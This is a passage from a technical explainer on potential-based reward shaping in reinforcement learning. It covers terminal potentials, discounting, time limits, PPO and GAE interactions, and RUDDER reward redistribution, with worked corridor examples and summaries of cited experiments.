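Designers have to estimate the optimal state values, because anyone who already knew them would not need to train. Ng and colleagues did this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. They also tested a potential half that size, which preserves the optimal policies too because the theorem holds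 for any potential Φ.

### Set the potential of terminal states to zero

If the episode ends in a state whose potential is not zero, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains after the cancellation. This term can change the best policy because the program's actions affect where and when the episode ends. Suppose we add an exit at position 0 of the corridor that ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. Reaching the goal is still better, with a return of 0.81. But if the exit has potential 1, taking it gives a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 1.4, and the best policy is to leave at once.

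*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) has a more extreme example. One ending gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, and the other gives no reward and has potential 1,000. With shaping, the ending with no reward becomes the better choice for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. The paper also describes a two-player game in which a large potential on the worst ending creates a new equilibrium there, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

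Giving all endings the same potential is sure to keep the same optimal policies only if there is no discounting and every policy reaches an ending. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 2 at both the goal and the exit, the return is 0.81 + 0.729 × 2 = 2.268 for reaching the goal and 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 for taking the exit. The exit gives the higher return because the program reaches it sooner, so its potential is discounted less. With a potential of −2 at both, the best policy is never to finish.

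Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping reward on the final move, but found that this also fails because the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the return. If position 0 has potential 1 and all other states have potential 0, the direct route earns −1 + 0.81 = −0.19, while the exit earns 0.5.

The zero condition also explains why adding a fixed bonus at every step can change the best policy. At γ = 0.9, a potential of −2 in every state would produce a bonus of 0.2 per step. The zero condition would require the bonus on the last move to be 0 − (−2) = 2 instead of 0.2, which would make up for all the bonuses the program gives up by finishing. Without that final bonus, wandering forever was worth more than reaching the goal.

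### Use the learner's own discount

A designer may write the shaping reward as Φ(s') − Φ(s), the difference in potential, and train with γ = 0.9. In the corridor, the program can move back and forth between positions 0 and 1 and receive shaping rewards of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on. Each gain comes one step before the loss that should cancel it, so discounting shrinks the loss more. The discounted total is 0.5 / 1.9 ≈ 0.263 instead of 0.

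The source of the surplus becomes clear after splitting the plain difference in two:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, and the rest is an extra reward for being in states with high potential. With the potentials above, this extra reward is too small to change the optimal policy, since the direct route has a return of 0.95 and moving back and forth between positions 1 and 2 has a return of about 0.737. If the potential rises by 0.7 per position instead of 0.5, moving back and forth returns about 1.032 and the direct route 1.006, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

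Using γ = 1 throughout removes the wage, but Klassen explains that the theorem then requires every policy to eventually reach an end state, with probability 1, from any starting point. The corridor does not meet this condition because a program can pace between positions 1 and 2 forever. Its running total then alternates between 0.5 and 1, so its return has no definite value to compare with the return from reaching the goal.

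### Decide what a time limit means

Training software often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. The correct potential at that point depends on whether the task itself has ended or would have continued past the cutoff.

Suppose the corridor has a two-step limit and the program's second step takes it to position 2, where the potential is 1. If the limit is part of the task, the program has failed and its two steps are worth 0. If the limit only helps with collecting data, the algorithm should include the rewards that would have followed, usually by adding the critic's estimate for the last state. If the next step would have reached the goal, an accurate critic of the shaped task predicts V(s) − Φ(s) = 1 − 1 = 0 for position 2.

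| Meaning of the limit | Potential at the cut | Computed value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of the task | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Interruption, with critic's estimate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Interruption, with critic's estimate | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Grześ treats an episode that is cut off as finished and sets the potential of its last state to zero, even if that state keeps its usual potential when an episode passes through it. His rule fits algorithms that assign the last state a value of zero. An algorithm that instead adds the critic's estimate of the last state's value must keep the usual potential, because the shaping rewards then leave a γⁿΦ(sₙ) term that cancels the −γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the estimate.

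Logging the shaping rewards separately and summing them over each episode, using the learner's discount, can expose mistakes with endings, discounts and time limits. For a finished episode, the sum should be −Φ(s₀), which is 0 in the corridor. The faulty exit gives 0.9, and the direct route with undiscounted shaping gives 0.14. For an episode interrupted after n steps, the sum should be γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

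### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for instance by learning it from the program's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that the existing proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes, and extended the guarantee to potentials that do. Their shaping reward uses the potential of each state at the time when the program arrives there:

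F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s).

The terms cancel as before, because the program loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. They no longer cancel if an implementation looks up both potentials at the moment of each move, since a state's potential can change between arrival and departure. Suppose position 1 has potential 0.5 when the program arrives from position 0, and an update lowers it to 0.2 before the program leaves. Arrival adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in discounted terms, but departure subtracts only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so 0.27 of extra reward remains.

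Müller and Kudenko rely on this extension. They show pairs of images from a simulated robot task to a small vision language model, which processes both pictures and text, and ask which image is closer to the goal. A second model learns from the answers, and its scores become the potential. After each round of learning, they recalculate all the stored shaping rewards with the newest potential, so that each state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves. They argue that wrong answers reduce the gain in learning speed but do not change the best policy, which lets them use cheaper models than a method that trains directly on the learned scores.

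### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice is often about actions ("brake here") and not about states. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, review an extension in which the potential covers both:

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a).

The terms still cancel except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. The same happens from every later state, so the value of each action falls by that action's potential. To recover the original best policy, the learner has to add the potential back before comparing actions.

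Without this correction, the learner can do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. At position 1 in the corridor, going right is worth 0.9, and going left and then straight to the goal is worth 0.729. Suppose an adviser gives going right a potential of 1 and every other action a potential of 0. The shaped values are then −0.1 for right and 0.729 for left, so an uncorrected learner goes left. Adding the potentials back restores the original values of 0.9 and 0.729.

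The correction suits algorithms that learn a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value. PPO's policy network outputs action probabilities directly, without comparing action values, so a designer would have to put the correction into the advantage estimates. A potential that depends only on the state doesn't need the correction.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

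It would be convenient to take any reward that an expert suggests and convert it into a safe form automatically. A method called dynamic potential-based advice seemed to do this. It learns a potential Φ(s, a) during training, with the negative of the expert's reward as its training signal. Once learning has settled, the potential satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −(expert's reward) + γΦ(s', a'),

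and moving the terms around gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = expert's reward. The program thus receives the expert's reward through a shaping term that looks potential-based. The original proof held that the only correction needed was the potential's initial value, so a potential that started at zero needed none.

Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is wrong, because the value of each action falls by the current potential rather than the initial one, and the current potential is no longer zero once learning begins. Without the right correction, the method amounts to adding the expert's reward directly, which carries the same risks as any hand-designed bonus.

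An experiment confirmed this on a grid of four squares, where an intentionally bad expert gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the program trained with the published method did not settle on the best policy, and more exploration did not help. The program did settle on the best policy with the current potential as the correction. But when the expert instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected version learned more slowly than a program with no advice. Good advice makes the learned potential more and more negative, so the correction subtracts more from the recommended actions than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

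Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The program learns its action values from the original reward, and the advice only biases its choice of action. This bias shrinks to zero before training ends. In their tests, the program eventually ignored bad advice and learned faster with good advice. However, they chose how fast the bias shrank to suit the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they faded it ten times faster for the bad expert than for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

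### Other changes that keep the best policies

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also preserves the optimal policies, as Ng and colleagues noted. Designers can combine scaling with potential-based shaping, and they can give the shaping reward any weight because a multiple of a potential is still a potential.

Skalse and colleagues describe another change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose a robot's grasp succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure then has the same expected value as a reward of 0.8 for every attempt. On a slippery surface where the grasp succeeds half the time, the first reward averages 0.5 and the second still averages 0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards with the same averages under one transition rule can have arbitrarily different averages under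 another, wherever the two rules give different outcome probabilities. This is a risk for anyone who learns a reward in simulation and uses it on a real robot. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk because its guarantee holds for every transition rule.

Skalse and colleagues also characterise every reward that preserves the set of optimal policies in a given task. A new reward does so exactly when there is a function Ψ(s) such that, for every state s and action a,

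expected value of [new reward + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. The condition means that the originally optimal actions must achieve this return and all others must fall short, by any amount.

The 0.1 bonus in the corridor meets this condition at γ = 0.9. The best returns with the bonus are 1.081, 1.09 and 1.1 for positions 0, 1 and 2. Stepping back is worth less, at 0.9 × 1.09 = 0.981 from position 2 and about 0.973 from position 1. A designer can check any bonus this way on a task small enough to solve exactly, but the check requires knowing the best actions, which on a large task are what training is supposed to find.

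A transformation that keeps individual rewards in the same order, such as taking the square root of positive rewards, can still change which sum of rewards is largest, and so change the optimal policy. Scaling rewards can also change the optimal policy if the learner maximises reward plus an entropy term, which favours random choices, because larger rewards make the entropy term count for less. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even with an entropy term.

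### Learning speed and imperfect learners

The theorem holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one. If the signs in the corridor example are reversed, so that the potentials are 0, −0.5 and −1, the direct route still has a discounted return of 0.81, but its three steps now give rewards of −0.45, −0.40 and 2. If the critic starts out predicting zero everywhere, its one-step errors discourage moving right until the program has reached the goal often enough to correct the predictions.

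Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn action values, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial values equal the potential. The potential therefore acts as a starting guess, and a bad guess takes extra training time to correct.

Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, often at a policy that is only locally best. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest preserving the order of all policies, not just the set of optimal ones. Potential-based shaping does this, but other changes may not. Suppose the corridor has both the exit worth 0.5 and a pit worth 0, and a new reward gives 0 for each step to the right and −1 for anything else. The best policy is the same, but a program that never finds the goal is no longer rewarded more for reaching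 the exit than for reaching the pit.

Even if a changed reward preserves the full ranking of policies, two learners can end up with different policies because they receive different rewards during training. The changed reward doesn't always improve the result. Forbes and colleagues tested three earlier policy-invariant methods of adding a novelty bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None did better than the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Their own method, which also preserves the optimal policies but lets the total bonus depend on the learner's actions, did better than the plain bonus.

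A perfect planner would gain nothing from shaping. Grześ examined R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and plans with it, assuming that unexplored states are highly valuable. If those states have potential zero, the potentials of explored states don't affect what R-max does next, however informative they are, because the best plan is the same with or without shaping. Shaping can speed up learning only where a learner's estimates are still wrong, and in PPO the critic produces those estimates.

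## What potential-based shaping does inside PPO

Potential-based shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, so it also leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. That gradient is the average of ∇log π(a | s) times the advantage over the states and actions that the policy produces, and none of these depends on the potential. This holds for every policy during training, so shaping can help PPO only by changing its advantage estimates.

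### The same gradient with different noise

The simplest estimator has no critic and multiplies ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) by the reward-to-go Gₜ. In a finished episode whose final state has potential zero, the shaping terms cancel except for −Φ(sₜ), so the shaped reward-to-go is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) and shaping acts as a baseline. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) state in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping leaves this estimator's expected update unchanged but can increase its variance.

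The earlier example with two equally likely actions, A worth 10 and B worth 12, shows both effects. If the starting state has potential Φ, a sample of B gives (12 − Φ) × 0.5 and a sample of A gives (10 − Φ) × (−0.5). Their average is 0.5 for any Φ, and their variance is (11 − Φ)²/4, which is 30.25 without shaping, 0 when Φ = 11, and 121 when Φ = −11. Any potential between 0 and 22 reduces the variance, and any potential outside that range increases it.

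Gupta and colleagues treat this as a limitation of potential-based shaping and propose learning how to weight an added reward instead. But their result covers an estimator without a critic. PPO's critic supplies its own baseline, which adapts to whatever reward the critic is trained on.

### Shaping as a starting guess for the critic

Suppose one critic predicts V(s) for the original reward, and a second critic, trained on the shaped reward, predicts V(s) − Φ(s). The second critic's one-step error is

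r + [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s).

The potentials cancel, leaving the first critic's one-step error. GAE adds up these errors, so for any given λ its estimates are the same in both cases. PPO then computes the same clipped objective and makes the same update.

The two critics continue to differ by Φ(s) as they learn. With the shaped reward, the critic's prediction and training target are both lower by Φ(s), so its error is the same as with the original reward. A run that uses the shaped reward with a critic network f(s) will therefore be identical to one that uses the original reward with the critic Φ(s) + f(s), given the same initial weights and random numbers. Software that rescales rewards or critic outputs can break this equivalence. Because a new network usually predicts values near zero, shaping the reward amounts to keeping the original reward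 and starting the critic near Φ.

For example, the discount is 0.9, and positions 0, 1 and 2 in the corridor have potentials 0, 0.5 and 1. The program moves from position 1 to position 2 and earns no original reward for that step.

| Reward and critic | Reward | Critic at 1 | Critic at 2 | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, new critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped, new critic | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
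| Original, critic started at Φ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Original, trained critic | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Shaped, trained critic | 0.40 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.12 |

Shaping makes a difference when the critic is new, but not once the critics are trained. With a new critic, the step to the right gets +0.40 and a step back to position 0 would get −0.50, whereas without shaping both get zero until the program first reaches the goal.

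The head start also helps only if the program reaches the goal before the critic learns to cancel the potential. While the program keeps failing, its expected return under the original reward is about zero everywhere, so the critic of the shaped task gradually learns to predict −Φ. The step from 1 to 2 then has an error of 0.40 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.5 = 0, so the potential no longer guides the program.

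This is the counterpart of Wiewiora's equivalence for Q-learning and similar methods. He also proved that, for a broad class of rules for choosing actions, the shaped learner behaves indistinguishably from an unshaped one whose values start at the potential. A Q-learner chooses actions by comparing their values, so changing the initial values directly affects its behaviour. PPO's critic influences the policy only through the advantages, to a degree that depends on λ.

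### GAE as shaping by the critic

PPO shapes its reward even when the designer adds no shaping term. If the critic's value function V is the potential, the shaped reward is r + γV(s') − V(s), which is the one-step TD error. Schulman and colleagues point out that summing these shaped rewards with discount γλ gives exactly the GAE estimate. In this reading, λ is an extra discount that the algorithm applies after shaping. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the combined discount is about 0.94, so the sum reaches roughly 17 steps ahead, compared with 100 for γ alone.

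A steeper discount normally hides the delayed effects of an action. Schulman and colleagues explain why it does less harm here using a response function, which measures how much the expected reward l steps later changes once the action is known. In the corridor without shaping, the response to the first step right appears two steps later, when the program reaches the goal. After shaping with an exact V, the expected one-step error at every later step is zero, whatever the program did first, so the whole response is immediate and discounting the later terms loses nothing on average. If V is wrong, part of the response stays in the later terms, and λ below 1 shrinks that part and biases the update.

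Unlike lowering λ, lowering the discount γ biases the gradient even with a perfect critic when the aim is an undiscounted return. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably for this reason.

A hand-written potential Φ adds to the shaping that PPO already does through its critic. With a shaped reward and a critic V', the total potential is Φ(s) + V'(s), and training adjusts only V' because the designer has fixed Φ.

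### Where shaping can still change the update

The critic matters more when λ is lower, and so does the potential. Take an episode that ends without any original reward, and a new critic that predicts zero everywhere. The GAE estimate comes entirely from the shaping terms and works out to

Âₜ = −Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

The first term, −Φ(sₜ), is the same for every action in sₜ, so only the remaining terms can favour one action over another, and they are multiplied by 1 − λ. At γ = 0.9, the potential of the next state has a weight of 0.9 when λ = 0 and 0.045 when λ = 0.95, although in the second case later potentials also contribute. When λ = 1, the remaining terms are zero and every action gets −Φ(sₜ), however far it took the program towards the goal. On a task with sparse rewards, complete episodes and λ = 1, potential-based shaping therefore gives no guidance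 before the first success and can only change the noise in the gradient estimate.

With short rollouts, the advantage estimate depends on the critic's prediction of future rewards even at λ = 1, because PPO software usually collects a fixed number of steps and uses that prediction in place of the rewards it has not yet seen. After n steps, the prediction has weight γⁿ in the estimate, and under shaping the estimate also includes the potential of the last state. With a new critic, the estimate will therefore be higher for actions that led to a high potential at the cutoff.

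When a neural network estimates the value function, the shape of Φ matters too, because the network has to learn V − Φ. A potential that captures the broad pattern of V leaves a small remainder that is easier to fit. But if Φ jumps by 1 at a doorway where V rises by 0.1, the network has to learn a sudden drop of 0.9, and until it does, the one-step errors around the doorway will distort the policy updates.

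Many implementations also subtract the mean advantage of each batch and divide by the standard deviation. If the advantages are identical with and without shaping, they remain identical after this normalisation. But suppose that in every state one action has an advantage of +0.1 and the other −0.1. Normalising turns these into +1 and −1, a gap of 2. Now suppose the critic has not yet adapted to the potential, and its predictions are 1 too low in half the states and 1 too high in the others. With λ = 1, the advantages become 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, and their standard deviation is about 1. After normalisation, the gap between the good and bad action in each state is only 0.2. The critic's errors cancel on average because they are the same for both actions in a state, but they shrink the useful part of the update to a tenth of its size.

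### A running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared direct and potential-based shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid robot. PPO controlled ten leg joints, and the robot had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The baseline reward covered speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falling. They then added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. The direct version added each term to the reward at every step, according to the robot's current posture. The potential-based version used the same functions as potentials and based the shaping reward on changes in them.

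Jeon and colleagues trained ten policies with potential-based shaping, ten with direct shaping and ten with the baseline reward alone, using 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and rollouts of 24 steps, or about a quarter of a second. They scored every policy on the baseline reward, and the three groups finished with similar scores. The policies trained with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, though Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potential-based shaping, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 with the baseline. Potential-based shaping may therefore make training more reliable, but with only ten runs per group, a twofold difference in variance could easily be chance.

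The policies differed more in behaviour than in score. Baseline policies tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping fixed this. Policies with direct shaping kept the body at 0.596 metres on average, almost exactly the designers' target height. Potential-based policies settled at 0.639 metres and scored higher on the baseline reward, so the target height was probably not the best one for running.

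The clearest result came from varying the weight of one term at a time from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Performance changed much less with potential-based terms than with direct ones. Large direct weights made the policy satisfy the added term but run worse, especially when the term rewarded an upright torso, since a running body naturally sways and leans into turns. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) report a similar sensitivity to velocity penalties in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*. Their policies learned all seven simulated control tasks without such a penalty, and large penalties generally lowered success. Zhang et al. also explain that a direct reward that depends only on the current state cancels from that step's advantage, because it is the same for every action. The rewards for later states do not cancel, so they still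 push the policy towards the rewarded posture.

The potential-based version was not strictly policy-invariant, because Jeon and colleagues set the discount to 1 in the shaping term and kept 0.99 in PPO. Training had been unstable with 0.99 in both. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that may explain the instability. With a positive potential, the discounted shaping reward is negative whenever the potential improves by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. For γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.9, that threshold is about 0.009. A robot that acts 100 times a second often improves by less than that in one step, so it receives a negative shaping reward even though it improved.

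As shown earlier, setting the discount to 1 leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s') per step. For the torso term, this is at most 0.01 at the normal weight and 0.1 at ten times that weight. The direct torso term, by contrast, adds up to 5 per step at its normal weight and 50 at ten times that weight. So even without the exact guarantee, the potential-based term changed the task very little, which probably explains much of its tolerance to bad weights.

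### A game with a known solution

On most tasks, nobody knows the ideal potential, so a disappointing result may only mean that the potential was poor. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by using a financial game with a known mathematical solution. A broker takes orders from clients, one of whom trades on private information, and must buy or sell on the open market to control its holdings. PPO chose the broker's trading speed at each of 5,000 steps per episode. The solution gives the best speed in every state and the best expected payoff from that state.

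PPO came close to the solution without random client orders, but with them its average payoff was −7.06, far below the best policy's 0.13. The network did not seem too small. Wong and Campajola trained the same kind of network to copy the best action directly in the version without random orders, and its typical error was 2.3 units of trading speed, compared with 5.5 for PPO.

They then used the optimal value as the potential. With this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action and falls below zero with the square of the distance from it. In principle, an action can then be judged from the next reward alone. They trained five pairs of policies for four million steps each. The two policies in a pair had the same initial weights, market data and settings.

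Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. It reduced the typical action error by 1.76, with an interval from −4.50 to 8.02, and both measures improved in three of the five pairs. Since PPO had fallen about 7.2 short of the best payoff, the payoff interval includes both serious harm and closing the whole gap. The experiment showed no reliable benefit, but five pairs are too few to rule out a large one.

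Shaping also increased the standard deviation of the per-step reward by about 75%, because each reward now included random changes in the value of the next state. But the added terms cancel over a whole episode, so the totals are exactly as variable as before. The extra noise affects the policy only if the algorithm stops summing rewards before the episode ends.

Wong and Campajola's tests of the critic suggest a cause for PPO's poor results. On the unshaped task, the critic explained about 93% of the variation in returns, so it could distinguish good states from bad ones, but it could not reliably identify the better of two similar actions. Wong and Campajola simulated trading somewhat faster or slower than the policy did in 120 test states, and the critic agreed with the simulations 51.7% of the time, which is close to chance. One action lasts a five-thousandth of the episode and hardly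 changes the state, so even a small error in the critic can hide the action's effect. Shaping by the optimal value does not remove this error, because the critic still has to learn how far the current policy falls short of the optimum.

The settings may also have wasted much of the potential's information. PPO used γ = 1 and λ = 0.99 with both rewards, so each advantage added up about 100 steps of shaped rewards, although the first shaped reward already indicated the quality of the action. Jeon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Westenbroek and colleagues combined a potential from a simulated value function with a discount factor of zero. They needed a larger discount factor only when the value function was too inaccurate. Wong and Campajola's comparison does not show whether the optimal value would have helped PPO with a lower λ.

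Another of their tests shows that a reward change can preserve the ranking of all policies and still make training worse. Multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the payoff in all five seeds, by an average of 29.24 (95% interval 24.54 to 33.93).

### Shifting the potential

Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the rewards but not the ranking of those states by potential. The reward changes by −(1 − γ)c on each ordinary step and by −c on the final step, which leads to a state with potential zero.

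Müller and Kudenko studied the effect on Q-learning. After an action is first tried, its estimated value is higher than those of untried actions if its shaped reward is more than (1 − γ) times the initial action value. They therefore choose c so that only steps towards higher potential exceed this threshold. If every step gives a reward of −1, the initial values are zero and γ = 0.95, then c is −20, which adds 20 to the reward for the last step and 1 to the reward for every other step.

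On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, Q-learning found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial values. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift led to very fast learning in some runs and no learning in others. The failures came from the bonus of 20, which the agent also received when the time limit ended an episode. As a result, it sometimes learned to return to the place where time had run out.

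The test was repeated with DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. In Mountain Car, which gives a reward of −1 per step, adding 1 to the reward on ordinary steps gave the most reliable results. In Cart Pole, which gives +1 per step, any positive addition kept performance near zero.

Müller and Kudenko did not test PPO, but the critic result shows that shifting the potential by c would start its critic off by c in every state. This changes the one-step errors by the same −(1 − γ)c on ordinary steps and −c at an ending. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, those changes are −0.1 and −10, so the shift mainly affects actions that end the episode. Every ending looks bad, including success, if the potential is too high, and good, including failure, if it is too low. The critic eventually corrects this, but by then the policy may have learned to avoid the goal or to fall over early.

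### Using the learner's own estimate as the potential

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. They tested this with DQN on 40 Atari games, with five seeds per setting. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. The median score across all games rose from about 45% to 60% of human level.

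The per-game counts are somewhat inflated, because Adamczyk and colleagues tried six values of η on each game and counted the best one. Their proof that learning converges covers η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.005 for γ = 0.99, but the best overall value in the experiments was about 2. They also saw gains on a pendulum task with TD3, which trains a policy network alongside its critic but does not use PPO's advantage estimates.

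There is less reason to expect a gain in PPO, which already uses its critic as a potential. With Φ = ηV', the one-step error becomes

r + (1 + η)[γV'(s') − V'(s)],

which is what ordinary PPO would compute with a critic whose output is 1 + η times as large. Adamczyk and colleagues derive a similar result for simple value learning, where their method is equivalent to a higher learning rate and smaller rewards. A PPO user could try a higher critic learning rate first.

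### Choosing a potential or improving the critic

A useful potential approximates the returns the agent can expect, in the same units as the reward. A potential close to the current policy's returns makes the first advantage estimates more accurate. A potential close to the best possible returns is more useful on sparse-reward tasks, where the current policy's returns are all zero and don't show how to improve. A designer can check a potential before training by comparing it with the returns from a few successful episodes. If it ranks the states wrongly or is off by a large constant, the critic will have to correct the error during training.

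Good potentials often come from a measure of progress that is easy to compute. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptMiner*, used PPO to reconstruct the text prompt behind a generated image. The original reward compares the target with a new image and arrives only when the prompt is complete. Their potential is each partial prompt's similarity to the target image, and the reward at the last step subtracts that potential. They report that training converged faster and stayed stable.

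Recorded data can also supply a potential, but the people or programs that produced the data may have had information that the learner lacks. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, illustrate this with a simulated hopping robot that cannot sense the angle of its thigh joint. It reached less than half the performance of a robot with full sensing, and using values learned in the usual way from the fully sensing robot's data as a potential did not close the gap. Juliani and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the best achievable return, assuming that any action the demonstrator rejected could have led to the best possible reward. Used as a potential, this bound outperformed both ordinary learned potentials and no shaping. They trained the robot with Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses old data and relies more heavily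 on its critic than PPO does, so the gain may not carry over to PPO.

A designer who has a good Φ can instead leave the reward unchanged and add Φ(s) to the critic's output. By the derivation above, PPO then makes the same updates. This avoids shaping mistakes that can change the best policy, such as giving the end of an episode a nonzero potential or using a different discount from the learner's. Standard code already sets the final value of finished episodes to zero and applies the learner's discount to the critic. The reward logs also still show the original reward. Training the critic on Φ before the first policy update has a similar effect if the network can fit it.

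A good potential adds little if the critic learns quickly. With thousands of parallel simulations, the critic can soon predict returns better than a hand-written potential. Training the critic more is then simpler than designing a potential, for example by training it on data from the starting policy before updating that policy. A potential helps more when data are hard to collect, successes are rare or rollouts are short. GRPO has no critic, and if it scores whole answers without discounting, potential-based shaping has no effect. All the answers to a question start from the same state, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

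A designer who knows what to do, and not just which states are promising, can build that knowledge directly into the policy. Wong and Campajola froze the broker's known solution, halved its trading costs, trained the critic alone for 100 updates, and then trained PPO to add a correction. The frozen policy earned 0.296, and the best possible was 0.530. PPO's correction improved on the frozen policy in all five seeds, but only by 0.005 on average, about 2% of the gap to the best possible.

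## Spreading a delayed return over earlier steps

Reward redistribution spreads an episode's return over the steps that led to it, keeping the total the same. Potential-based shaping instead adds rewards that cancel over an episode and leaves the original reward at the step where it occurs. If that is the last step, earlier actions still get their credit from the critic or from a noisy reward-to-go.

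*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that learns where in an episode to place the reward, and much of the later work builds on it. Its theory covers tasks with finite episodes and undiscounted rewards, so γ is 1 in this section unless stated otherwise.

### Return-equivalence

Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start of the episode in both. The optimal policies are the ones with the highest expected return, so both versions have the same optimal policies.

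Redistribution gives a stronger guarantee that the total reward in every episode stays the same. A given policy produces each episode with the same probability under the original and redistributed rewards, so its expected return also stays the same. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for tasks in which the program sees only part of the state.

Under this guarantee, the designer can put the rewards at any step. They can give the whole return at the first step, or follow a large early reward with a negative one. All these versions share the same best policies, but the placement may affect how quickly a learning algorithm finds them, or whether it finds them at all.

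### Paying for changes in a prediction

RUDDER trains an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from step to step, to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. The new reward for each step is the change in this prediction since the previous step. At the end of the episode, RUDDER adds the difference between the actual return and the last prediction as an extra reward, so that the new rewards sum to the actual return.

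Suppose a program makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and earns a reward of 1 only if both are 1. It currently picks at random. An exact predictor of the reward starts at 0.25, the chance that both choices will be 1. The first redistributed reward includes this 0.25, which is the same in every episode.

| Choices | Prediction after first choice | Prediction after second choice | First payment | Second payment | Total |
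|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first choice changes the prediction by +0.25 or −0.25. The second changes it by +0.5 or −0.5 if the first was 1, and leaves it unchanged if the first was 0. These changes equal the advantages of the choices. When the original reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each redistributed reward after the first is the change in the probability of success.

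The network needs the right inputs to identify the actions that affected the return. If the last state includes the final score, the network can predict the return from that state alone, without using anything earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. They instead give the network the differences between consecutive states, so it has to store important events when they happen.

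### No expected future reward

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every action, the expected sum of the later payments is zero. They prove that this happens exactly when the expected payment for each step after the first is

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where Q is the action value in the original task under the current policy. In the example, after a first choice of 1, the second payment is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so its average is zero. The program can therefore learn the value of an action by averaging the payments it receives immediately.

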